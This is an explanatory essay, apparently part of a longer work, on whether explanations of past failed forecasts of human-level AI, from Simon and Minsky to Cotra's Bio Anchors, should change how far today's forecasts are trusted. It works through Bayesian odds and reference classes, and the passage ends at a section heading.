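# Does a good explanation of past forecasting failures make today's AI forecasts more credible?

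## What is the argument, and what would make it a good one?

Artificial intelligence (AI) forecasters try to predict when computers will reach particular levels of ability. The most debated level is human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Researchers have published predicted dates for it since the 1950s, and several of the best-known early dates passed without anyone building it. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the old forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, had encountered the usual criticism that people repeatedly over-hyped AI, so today's projections are probably too optimistic as well.

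Forecasters who face this charge rarely deny the old failures. They explain them, most often by pointing out that early computers were far too weak. The reply has four steps:

1. Earlier forecasts of human-level AI failed.
2. They failed because of a certain cause.
3. That cause no longer operates.
4. So the earlier failures do not count against today's forecast.

A builder can make the same case. Suppose he promised a kitchen for June and finished it in September. He blames a supplier who delivered the tiles late, says he has changed suppliers, and asks his next client to trust an October date. Any step of this argument can fail even if the others hold. Perhaps he never promised June, because the contract gave him twelve weeks from the day the council approved the plans, and the council took until the end of June. Perhaps the tiles did come late, but the plumber was still working in August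 and the job would have overrun anyway. The new supplier may buy from the same warehouse as the old one. And even if he is right about the promise, the cause and the fix, October may be wrong for some other reason. If he never leaves slack in a schedule, for example, any other delay could make him late again.

Philosophers of science debate a similar argument, the "pessimistic induction", which says that past scientists had good evidence for theories that turned out false, so our theories are probably false too. Roush replies in *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction* that an induction from past cases fails if the next case differs from them in a way we know is relevant to the outcome. Today's scientists use different methods from their predecessors, so Roush thinks the pessimist must show that the cases are still alike.

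But the difference has to be relevant. AI forecasters in every decade since the 1950s have had faster computers than those in the decade before, and could have said so. If forecasters who turned out to be wrong could have cited the same difference, it cannot by itself distinguish today's forecast from theirs.

### When has a forecast failed?

Many modern forecasts spread probability over a range of years, and summaries quote the median, the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, such a date is about equally likely to prove too early or too late. If the event comes in 2046, that does not make a median of 2040 a bad forecast.

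The better test is calibration, which is measured across many forecasts. A well-calibrated forecaster's 10% predictions come true about a tenth of the time. In one expert survey that Asterisk checked, the experts had placed six AI milestones too early and six too late, so they had no overall lean towards optimism or pessimism. Nobody can run that check on forecasts of human-level AI, because there is only one event to forecast. Many of the older forecasters also did not give probabilities. For the 95 dated predictions compared in *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), Armstrong had to use the midpoint of a range, or the single year named, as a stand-in for the median.

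Forecasts can be too early or too late, and people offer explanations for both kinds of miss. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* includes examples of each. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the median forecast was a top score of 88%, but the actual figure was 81%. Some forecasters had reasoned that coding tasks especially suited the newest models and that developers were tuning their systems for the test. On Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, forecasts were too low. One explanation was that forecasters had overestimated how reluctant companies would be to publish scores that might suggest an ability to carry out attacks. The four steps also apply to overcautious forecasts, so the cause given for the caution has to be real and must no longer be present.

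### Where the error can lie

A forecaster always needs more than one idea to arrive at a date. Suppose a forecast rests on the view that AI improves mainly as developers use more compute, the amount of calculation available to build or run a system, counted in operations. That view is the forecast's central claim, the idea about how AI advances that the forecast depends on and the forecaster wants to keep. To get a date from it, the forecaster must add auxiliary assumptions about how much compute human-level AI takes, how fast chips get cheaper, and how much companies will spend.

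Without those additions, the forecaster has only a conditional forecast, which Armstrong and Sotala define as "if A, then B will happen". A conditional forecast can be right even when the predicted date is badly wrong, because the condition may be met sooner or later than expected. It can also rest on an unstated assumption. For example, Armstrong and Sotala describe "Moore's law hence AI" forecasts, which extend the steady growth of computer power to the point where machines match the brain. These forecasts hold only if human-level AI requires no new insight, and many of the forecasters never argued for that.

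Early in the twentieth century, the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed out that a failed prediction shows that at least one of the assumptions behind it is wrong, but not which one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates this with two planets. Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted. Astronomers kept the mechanics and rejected the assumption that the solar system had only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit was off as well, so they again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. Mercury's orbit remained unexplained until Einstein's general relativity replaced Newton's theory.

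So blaming an auxiliary assumption can be reasonable. The two cases differed in whether anyone found the planet. An explanation is ad hoc if it has no independent support and someone adopts it only to save a claim from a failed prediction. The Vulcan explanation became ad hoc when searches failed to find the planet. The blame can also be shared. Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, asks how much the failure counts against the central claim and how much against each assumption.

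### Kinds of explanation

Explanations of failed forecasts come in several kinds, and they have very different consequences for the next forecast.

The most precise kind of explanation traces the failure to a wrong input. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a forecast called Biological Anchors, or Bio Anchors. She estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI with human-like abilities, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then worked out when developers would have that much. Her dates centred on the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that this was about twenty years too late and attributes most of the error to one input, the rate of algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress is the improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same result with less compute. Cotra had assumed about 30% a year, and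 later data put it at 200%.

The error matters because it compounds. Effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress, grew about 10.7-fold a year on the later figures. Cotra and a follow-up model by Tom Davidson had expected about 3.6-fold. When John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, its median moved from 2043 to 2030. This is close to a rerun with actual inputs, which tests whether an old model gives the right answer when fed the inputs that really occurred, though the newer figures also include companies' plans for the next few years. A forecaster with this kind of explanation can keep the model, replace the number, and ask whether the other numbers have any better support. But 2030 matches what many forecasters now expect, which is a weaker check than matching the date of the event itself.

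Some forecasts get the event right but the date wrong. In 1957 Herbert Simon forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and a computer beat the champion in 1997. A forecaster who makes this kind of mistake can keep the idea but should lengthen the timetable, in this case fourfold. However, it is easy to claim that a forecast was merely early when the event hasn't happened yet, and nobody can yet tell whether the forecast was early or wrong.

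Muehlhauser quotes Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who recalled that young AI scientists of Simon's time expected great chess playing to reveal the core of human intellectual behaviour. It didn't, and the machine that won in 1997 could do very little else. The central claim was wrong, so correcting the timetable would not have rescued it. A forecaster who admits this has to start again from a different claim. The old failures are then weaker evidence about the new forecast, but so are any old successes, and the new claim has no track record.

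Bad luck is a fourth kind of explanation, and it implies no change to the next forecast. It is a fair excuse only if the forecaster stated a probability beforehand, and it quickly becomes less plausible with repeated misses, since three independent misses that each had a 10% chance would all happen only one time in a thousand. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median, so bad luck could explain her miss, but not very plausibly. Luck can also make a forecaster look more skilled than they are. Cotra averaged several very different guesses about the compute required, and the result now looks about right. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* leaves open whether that was sound method or good luck.

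Last, the forecaster may never have made the forecast, as Marvin Minsky insisted about a prediction that *Life* magazine attributed to him in 1970. If his denial is true, there is no failure to explain, and removing the prediction from the record makes the next forecast neither better nor worse.

### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

People draw at least three different conclusions from a correct explanation of a past forecasting failure: that the failure no longer counts against the new forecast, that the new forecast is more probable than it was before any failure, and that listeners will find the forecaster more believable. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence, shows how much the first two differ.

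The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 60% is odds of 3 to 2. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls the odds ratio rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the claim's probability before the evidence, and the posterior is its probability after. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, one below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves its probability unchanged.

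A client starts out 60% confident that the builder plans his jobs well. If good planners finish 20% of their jobs late and bad planners 60%, one late kitchen has a likelihood ratio of 20/60, or 1/3. It lowers the odds that the builder is a good planner from 3/2 to 1/2, so the client's confidence falls to 33%.

Now the client confirms that a strike, unrelated to the builder's planning, stopped every tile delivery in town for months. Any builder would have finished late, however well they planned. The likelihood ratio for the late kitchen is therefore 1, and confidence returns to 60% but no higher, because the strike only removes the late kitchen as evidence of bad planning. Roush's argument has the same limit. A relevant difference between us and our predecessors removes a reason to doubt our theories, but it doesn't show that they are true.

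To become more than 60% confident in the builder, the client needs evidence that is more probable if he is a good planner than if he is a bad one. Suppose every other kitchen in town ran six months late and his ran three. If good planners would manage that half the time and bad planners one time in five, the likelihood ratio is 2.5, which raises the odds from 1.5 to 3.75 and the client's confidence to 79%. The discovery of Neptune supported Newton's mechanics in a similar way, since finding a new planet near the calculated spot would have been a remarkable coincidence if the mechanics were badly wrong, although it was still not the final theory. Most explanations of failed forecasts come without such evidence, so they can at most restore confidence in the forecast to its original level.

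Whether listeners believe a forecaster depends on psychology, and their belief can change when the evidence has not. In *Building Central Bank Credibility*, McMahon and Rholes (2024) tested this with inflation forecasts. American participants saw three years of a simulated central bank's forecasts next to actual inflation, then made their own forecast. They next saw the bank's new forecast and could revise theirs, and they were paid for accuracy. McMahon and Rholes measured credibility by how far participants moved towards the bank's forecast, as a share of the initial gap between the two forecasts.

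In one part of the experiment, McMahon and Rholes showed 679 people a forecasting record in which the worst errors were the most recent, along with one of six written statements. Putting the bank's outlook into words, without adding any information, raised its credibility. Some statements also gave a reason for the errors. McMahon and Rholes found no difference between blaming unforeseeable shocks and blaming the bank's own policy mistakes, even though the two have quite different implications for its next forecast. This suggests that listeners may not weigh the reasons they are given. The comparison with other forecasters did matter, and admitting that the bank had done worse than its peers eliminated the gain in credibility.

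Other research supports this. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, the confidence of forecasters and users is key to how repeated errors change a source's credibility. *Anchors aweigh*, a Bank of England paper, reports that people's expectations move sharply away from a central bank's forecast after a miss, and that revised forecasts bring them only partway back. The shift was smaller when the bank had shown a range of possible outcomes before the miss.

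## Which AI forecasts failed, and how have the failures been explained?

Most of the famous failed AI forecasts come from Herbert Simon, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky, who made them between 1957 and 1970. People usually quote these forecasts one sentence at a time, but the originals are more varied. Some give a deadline, some a probability, and some neither.

In November 1957, Simon gave a talk at the banquet of an operations research conference in Pittsburgh, making four predictions for the next ten years. He and Allen Newell, another founder of AI research, wrote the talk together and published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). The blog post Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the predictions. Besides a computer chess champion, Simon and Newell expected computers to discover and prove an important new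 theorem and to write music that critics found aesthetically valuable. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs, "or of qualitative statements".

The chess and theorem forecasts had clearly failed by 1967. The music forecast is hard to score because Simon and Newell did not say how many critics had to approve, and the psychology forecast is hard to score because many psychological theories were already qualitative statements. In the same talk, they also came close to forecasting human-level AI, saying that machines would handle the whole range of problems to which people have applied their minds, but the only date they gave was "a visible future".

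Simon and Newell based their optimism on a few working programs, including one that proved theorems, one that played fairly good checkers, and one that designed small electric motors. They admitted that there were still very few successful examples. But they thought programmers could already get intuition, insight and learning out of "any large high-speed computer", without waiting for better hardware.

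Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, made a nearly as bold forecast in 1961. According to Muehlhauser, he thought it possible but doubtful that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times faster than the 704, a 1950s computer. In the same year Minsky said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. He was 33 and lived until 2016, but the word "may" makes the forecast hard to refute. He was firmer in 1967, when he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

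Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, was more careful about probability. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until some time between 1972 and 1989. This assumed that somebody would build one within the next hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1964), he set a higher target, a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity, and judged it more probable than not that one would exist before the century ended. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), his central date was about 1994, give or take ten years, so the expected wait had grown from 20 years in 1959 to 24.

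Good did consider hardware, comparing the brain's billions of neurons with electronic parts that might soon run a million times as fast. He also expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a very large artificial neural network, and today's leading AI systems are built on neural networks. His idea about how AI would advance has therefore proved much more accurate than his dates.

Opinion in the field varied more than these three men's forecasts suggest. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Of those who answered, 27% expected computers with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The first group's forecast had failed by 1992 and the second's by 2022, but that of the third and largest group has not yet failed. *Forecasting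 and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), which also published the results, described machines as still remote from human thought.

Michie's poll is weak evidence. He warned that forecasters had no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress, so he could only record opinions. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were.

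### Two disputed quotations

The most extreme forecast in the usual lists of failures comes from a November 1970 *Life* magazine article, in which the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied the quotation, but the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an online catalogue, lists it as a falsified forecast without mentioning his denial.

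Muehlhauser collected the evidence about the denial, and most of it supports Minsky. Two historians of AI report that he protested when the article came out, and one of them says he wrote a long rebuttal, though Muehlhauser did not find a copy. The protest came years before the forecast's deadline, so Minsky was not disowning a forecast that had already failed. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the quotations in the article were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and said the robot Shakey could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

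Minsky's actual view in 1970 is less certain. He later said he had shared the view of John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, that an intelligent machine would take "four to four hundred years". The earliest source Muehlhauser found for McCarthy expressing such a view dates from 1977. But in a letter from Stanford University (1972), McCarthy told Michie that the goal might take five hundred years or only five. McCarthy therefore held the view by April 1972, seventeen months after the *Life* article, which makes Minsky's recollection more plausible but doesn't confirm it. The uncertainty about his view in 1970 doesn't affect his 1967 forecast.

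The other disputed quotation comes from Simon, who wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". The entry in The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions dates the sentence to 1965, which moves the deadline from 1980 to 1985, and leaves out the passage around it. Simon went on to say that people would keep many jobs because of comparative advantage, the principle that a firm gives machines the work where their lead over people is greatest and leaves people the rest. He expected people to keep some kinds of problem solving, face-to-face services, and work on rough ground.

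Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have meant human-level AI. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) goes further and finds that the predictions in Simon's paper held up remarkably well. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job even when a machine could do it better, so Simon could predict that people would keep some jobs and still think machines would be able to do them. He was roughly right about which work people would still be doing, but wrong about what machines would be capable of by 1980.

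The catalogue is harsh on Good in a different way, because it marks his "more probable than not" forecast as falsified. Someone who gives events a probability a little above one half expects to be wrong about nearly half of them.

### One wave of hype or two?

Critics who say AI has been repeatedly overhyped usually cite at least two waves, one in the 1960s and one in the 1980s. Muehlhauser checked this by reading or skimming several histories of AI and tracing many of the well-known forecasts to their original texts. He found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures.

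The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to a narrow task. One called R1 configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Researchers who searched for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, all of which extrapolated computer power and had little to do with expert systems. AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, at a panel where senior figures urged colleagues not to repeat the old mistakes.

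If Muehlhauser is right, there was only one wave of failed predictions of human-level AI, and the disappointment with expert systems was not a second. But he says the evidence is mixed. In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and a *Fortune* article the next year opened with the question of whether researchers were close to a breakthrough, then explained at length why they weren't. He also describes his study as incomplete and unsystematic.

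Muehlhauser also asked whether he would have believed the optimists at the time. He thinks he might have if he had done fewer than 15 hours of research, mostly by talking to people like Simon and Minsky. After more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with sceptics such as Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who said in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. He admits that he can't judge this without hindsight.

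In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) compared the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI became a field, with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 attack on AI research. They argue that the experts behind the proposal should, by every reasonable measure, have been more reliable than an outsider like Dreyfus, but that Dreyfus turned out to be more reliable.

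Sceptics made bad forecasts as well. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that computers couldn't translate between human languages because they lacked the necessary intuition, but they now do so every day. Muehlhauser found most of Taube's case unpersuasive even by the standards of the time, since Taube seemed to argue that machine learning was impossible while admitting that some programs had already learned to play games.

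### Why did the forecasts fail?

The best-known explanation is that early computers were too weak. The roboticist Hans Moravec reached this view in the early 1970s as a student at Stanford. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to process even simple stereo vision in real time, and the rest of the nervous system does far more. AI researchers' computers had run at about a million operations per second for 20 years, and they stayed there for another 15. Once they began to get faster in the 1990s, robots started to succeed at previously hopeless tasks, such as driving long distances at speed.

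Moravec's adviser, McCarthy, disagreed with him. As Moravec remembers it, McCarthy wrote in many essays that existing computers were powerful enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. In his letter from Stanford University, McCarthy said that researchers had probably not identified the fundamental problems yet, and that solving them might take genius like Newton's or Einstein's. He may have been explaining a failure of his own, since Moravec reported elsewhere that McCarthy had started the Stanford project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in ten years.

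Dreyfus thought the researchers were wrong to treat thinking as the manipulation of symbols according to explicit rules, because people rely heavily on context and know-how that they can't spell out. Muehlhauser expected to find Dreyfus's 1965 report weak, but judged its criticisms largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Shannon had made a related point in 1961. He said that brains and computers work so differently that tasks like pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of machine, in which no single component has a simple job. He expected engineers to have small enough components within a decade, but was less sure that anyone would work out the theory.

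Dreyfus has an advantage over most people who explain failed forecasts, because he gave his reasons before the main deadlines had passed. But he also needs a charitable reading, because he often wrote that a "digital computer" could never do something when, according to Muehlhauser, he meant a computer programmed in the style of the 1960s. Simon's defenders ask for similar charity. The surrounding text gives some support to both readings, and a critic who reads one man charitably should do the same for the other.

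Other researchers blamed the programs' lack of knowledge. Programs of the time solved problems by searching through possibilities, which multiply too fast for any search to cover them all. Michie called this "combinatorial explosion" the natural enemy of the AI researcher and saw stored knowledge as the way to control it. His best example was DENDRAL, a program by Edward Feigenbaum and the biologist Joshua Lederberg that worked out the structure of chemical compounds. For one compound, more than 11.4 million structures fitted the formula. The program's chemical theory and one kind of measurement cut these to 22,366, and a second kind of measurement left one. On certain classes of compounds, DENDRAL did better than postdoctoral chemists.

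Michie applied the same diagnosis to the failure of machine translation. In a sentence about councillors who refuse some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence", "they" refers to the councillors. If the sentence ended "because they advocated revolution", "they" would refer to the women. A program translating the sentence into a language where "they" has a gender must work out which group is meant, and it needs knowledge of politics to do so because the grammar is the same in both cases.

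The expert systems of the 1980s put this explanation into practice. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat went further with Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. Expert systems earned money in narrow fields, and Cyc ran for decades, but neither led to human-level AI. Either AI lacked more than knowledge, or writing knowledge down by hand was the wrong way to supply it.

Another explanation for the failures is that governments cut funding. The US government cancelled its funding for machine translation after a critical report in 1966. In 1973 the Lighthill report led Britain to end support for AI research at all but two universities, and the American military research agency DARPA cut back at about the same time. This is a weak excuse for the early forecasts. Simon's ten years ran out in 1967, well before the cuts of 1973, and governments cut funding largely because the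 results had disappointed them. Muehlhauser also cites the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who wrote that overall funding held up through the 1970s and called 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

The last explanation is that forecasters had reasons to promise too much. Patrick Winston, a leading AI researcher, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, the field had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". In 1959, Good had noticed that Frank Rosenblatt, who invented an early neural network, the perceptron, had won a lot of publicity and a $100,000 grant, although he seemed to have withdrawn all his mathematical results. *Conversable Economist* suggests a more innocent version, in which the most imaginative experts get so excited about progress that they understate the difficulties. This fits Good better, since he was a mathematician in the Royal Naval Scientific Service and did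 not run an AI laboratory.

### What would have to be true today?

All of these explanations fit the fact that nobody built human-level AI by 1980. They differ in what a forecaster would have to show today to claim that the obstacle has gone.

| Explanation | The obstacle has gone if | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Too little compute | Known methods can reach human level with the compute that developers have, or will have by the forecast date | Compute is easy to measure, but the amount needed is not |
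| Missing breakthroughs | Researchers have made the necessary discoveries and need no more | Very hard, because nobody has a full list of the problems |
| Wrong picture of the mind | Today's methods do not depend on hand-written rules, and whatever replaced the rules is good enough | Neural networks learn from examples, which settles the first half. Only performance can settle the second |
| Too little knowledge | Systems have picked up the common sense that programmers failed to write down, and can use it | Test them on ordinary situations they have not met before |
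| Lost funding | Developers have enough money now, and investors will keep paying until the forecast date | Present spending is visible, but future spending needs its own forecast |
| Incentives to promise too much | The forecaster gains nothing from naming an early date, or has an accurate record despite the incentive | Look at who pays the forecaster and at earlier forecasts with known outcomes |

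Moravec and McCarthy worked in the same laboratory and saw the same programs fail, but their explanations implied different forecasts. Moravec's implied that every improvement in hardware brought human-level AI closer, while McCarthy's implied that faster computers would make little difference until someone had the missing ideas. Both explanations made failure in the 1970s about equally likely, so the failure is little evidence for one over the other. To tell which is right, a forecaster needs a case where one obstacle, slow hardware or missing ideas, is removed and the other remains.

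Expert systems are close to such a case. In 1984 the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank said that these systems largely used 20-year-old programming techniques, which had become practical only because computing had got cheaper. So weak hardware had held back some useful programs. But they also thought that truly significant advances would have to wait for breakthroughs in programming, which suggests that hardware and programming were both obstacles.

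If several obstacles were real, a forecaster has to show that all of them are gone. Suppose she is 80% sure that developers now have enough compute, 80% sure they have the right methods, and 80% sure their systems have enough knowledge. If these judgements are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

The obstacles behind failed forecasts may not be independent, because one remedy can remove several of them. Moravec hoped that a big enough computer could also be used to evolve the missing algorithms. A forecaster who relies on the same hope today needs evidence that more compute produces such algorithms, as well as evidence that there is more compute.

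The choice of explanation also limits how precise the new date can be. Someone who blames a lack of compute can estimate a year by extending a trend in hardware, but there is no such trend for discoveries that nobody has yet identified. This is why McCarthy's range ran from five to five hundred years.

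## How much do old failures count against new forecasts?

An explanation of past failures can usually restore at most the trust lost because of them, so its value depends on how much trust was lost. That depends partly on who made the failed forecasts.

### Whose record counts?

A critic judging a new forecast of when human-level AI will arrive can look at the forecaster's own record, the record of her method, or the record of everyone who has forecast AI. Her own record is the best evidence of her judgement, but it is usually short, and it may be empty if she only forecasts events decades away. Her method has a longer record. If she extends the growth of computing power until machines match the brain, for instance, the critic can check earlier forecasts that did the same. The record of all AI forecasters is longer still, but most of them had little in common with her.

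Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. A reference class is the set of past cases with which someone compares a new one. Every forecast belongs to many such sets with different failure rates, and no rule picks out the right one. A narrow set resembles the new case but contains few examples, and widening it adds examples that may not resemble the case at all. Including forecasts from outside AI doesn't help much either, since Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at old forecasts that reached at least ten years ahead and found that many were too vaguely worded to score.

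People can also pick a record that suits their conclusion. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, an online list from 2026, names 23 people whose dated forecasts about AI and automation failed, all but one because they were too early. The list contains only failures, so it cannot show how often forecasters fail. Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, looks at a few people who staked their careers on AI becoming enormously important. He had thought this a bad bet, and now says it succeeded beyond anything he imagined. But both Matthews and Keenable chose their cases knowing how they had turned out.

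An old failure counts more against a new forecast when both might have the same cause than when the forecasters merely share a profession or method. If Minsky went wrong because he underestimated how hard it is to give machines common sense, his failure counts against the forecasts of anyone who might be underestimating that difficulty now.

### The largest collection of forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala made the best-known attempt to use the record of AI forecasters as a whole. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), searched the literature for them and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive.

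Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He took the midpoint of ranges, and had to decide whether a phrase like "during this century" meant a range or an end date. If a forecaster gave a date only for a weaker or a much stronger kind of AI, Armstrong used that date unadjusted. For a survey he used the median response, so a poll of dozens of experts counted the same as one person's remark.

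The forecasts often differed by 50 years or more, but many put human-level AI a similar number of years after the forecast was made. Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 forecasts as expert, and 21 of these (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. So did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%). They also plotted the 15 forecasts that had already failed, and saw an "uncanny similarity" to the other two groups. They concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at forecasting human-level AI, and that recent forecasts may well have the same biases as the failed ones.

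Armstrong and Sotala also tested a rival theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. It fit the data poorly. Of the 55 forecasts for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the expected date of death.

The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public spreadsheet had a column for forecasts that relied on "expert authority" but none for expertise. A forecast relied on expert authority if an expert gave no further reason for it or a non-expert deferred to experts. That column had 62 entries, the same as the supposed number of experts. I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and three others therefore appeared in both groups, as experts when they offered no argument and as non-experts when they did. Armstrong and Sotala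 agree that this was an error. It also weakens their comparison with failed forecasts, which used the same mislabelled group as its experts.

Armstrong then counted the forecasts again by the forecaster's field. Among researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence, 54% of forecasts fell 10 to 25 years ahead. The figure was 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. So the habit of predicting AI in about 20 years is strongest among enthusiasts and fairly weak among ordinary AI researchers.

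Another problem is that the sample draws heavily on three groups. Muehlhauser found that they made about 70% of the 65 individual forecasts in an edited version of the collection. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from people the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. MIRI had created the website where most of Kruel's interviews appeared, and had also commissioned the search for forecasts. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers with friends in machine learning would have found quite different forecasts.

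People who publish forecasts may also be unusually optimistic. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, people predict earlier dates in public statements than similar people do in surveys. The handful of forecasts from before 1980 probably also gave earlier dates, as a group, than later ones.

The comparison with failed forecasts has another weakness, which is that a forecast could count as failed in 2012 only if its date had already passed. A forecast made in 1990 for 2050 could not be in that group, so the group was bound to consist mostly of short waits. A shared waiting time also doesn't prove a shared error. Someone who said "twenty years" in 1960 was wrong by 1980, but someone who said it in 2010 was predicting 2030, which hasn't come yet. The clustering does suggest that some forecasters pick a comfortably distant date rather than work one out, and if people say "twenty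 years" in every decade, a reader learns very little from hearing it again.

### Do false alarms count?

Critics of AI forecasts often cite a much wider class of cases, the things people once worried about that turned out fine. In 2024 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, attacked a version of this argument from social media that he called the "coffeepocalypse": people once feared coffee and coffee proved safe, so AI will be safe too. That dispute is about danger rather than dates, but critics make the same inference from failed AI forecasts.

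Alexander's basic objection is that people have also worried too little, as they did about tobacco and leaded petrol. He then looks for a better argument behind the coffee example. It might show that alarms can be false, but that refutes only someone who is completely certain of disaster. It might be a reminder of many other false alarms, but then the critic has to show that false alarms are more common than ignored warnings, and Alexander doubts that anyone has done this or could. Or it might be one data point among many. But if a critic went looking for a false alarm and found one, we learn only that at least one exists, which we already knew.

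Alexander admits that his own side argues in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to point out that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander enjoyed this story as a warning against calling superintelligent AI impossible, until he noticed that it had the same form as the argument about coffee.

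The best reply to Alexander uses the record that he says nobody has compiled. Suppose somebody compiled it, without choosing cases to suit a conclusion, and found that 5% of new technologies prove seriously dangerous. Suppose also that people raise the alarm about 90% of the dangerous ones and 60% of the harmless ones. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 90/60, or 1.5, so it raises the probability of danger only from 5% to about 7%. If people raised the alarm about just 6% of harmless technologies, an alarm would raise the probability to 44%. A listener who can't judge the technical arguments, and knows only that people are alarmed, should therefore care a great deal about how often such alarms are false.

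But frequent false alarms only make the next alarm uninformative, so the listener goes back to the probability she would have given if nobody had spoken. They don't lower that probability, and they have no bearing on the quality of the technical arguments.

In a second essay the same year, *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (Astral Codex Ten), Alexander considers people who repeat the same warning. A doctor tells a patient not to take 100 mg of an untested drug because it may not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor repeats the warning at 250 mg and 500 mg, and the patient is fine both times. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had claimed only that some dose would kill and that nobody knew which.

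People whose warnings don't come true should lose more trust the more confident the warnings were. Alexander compares a theory that each new shipment of weapons to Ukraine has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear strike with a theory that the chance is zero. Someone who starts out undecided between them and sees three shipments without a strike should still give the first theory a 48.5% chance of being right. He contrasts this with an imaginary pundit who puts the chance of dictatorship at 90% every time a certain party wins. A listener who trusts her estimate as much as his own near-zero one starts by putting the chance at 45%. After the party has won three times without a dictatorship, he should put it at 0.09%.

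Alexander's doctor knows that every drug is toxic at some dose and that the risk rises with the dose, an advantage that AI forecasters may lack. Alexander thinks AI is similar, because it has to become powerful at some level of technology. A sceptic could accept that and still argue that 70 years without human-level AI suggest it is much harder to build than people thought, so the chance of building it in any given year is also lower than they thought. Estimating how much lower requires a model that treats the difficulty as unknown and the failures as evidence about it.

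### The price of seventy failed years

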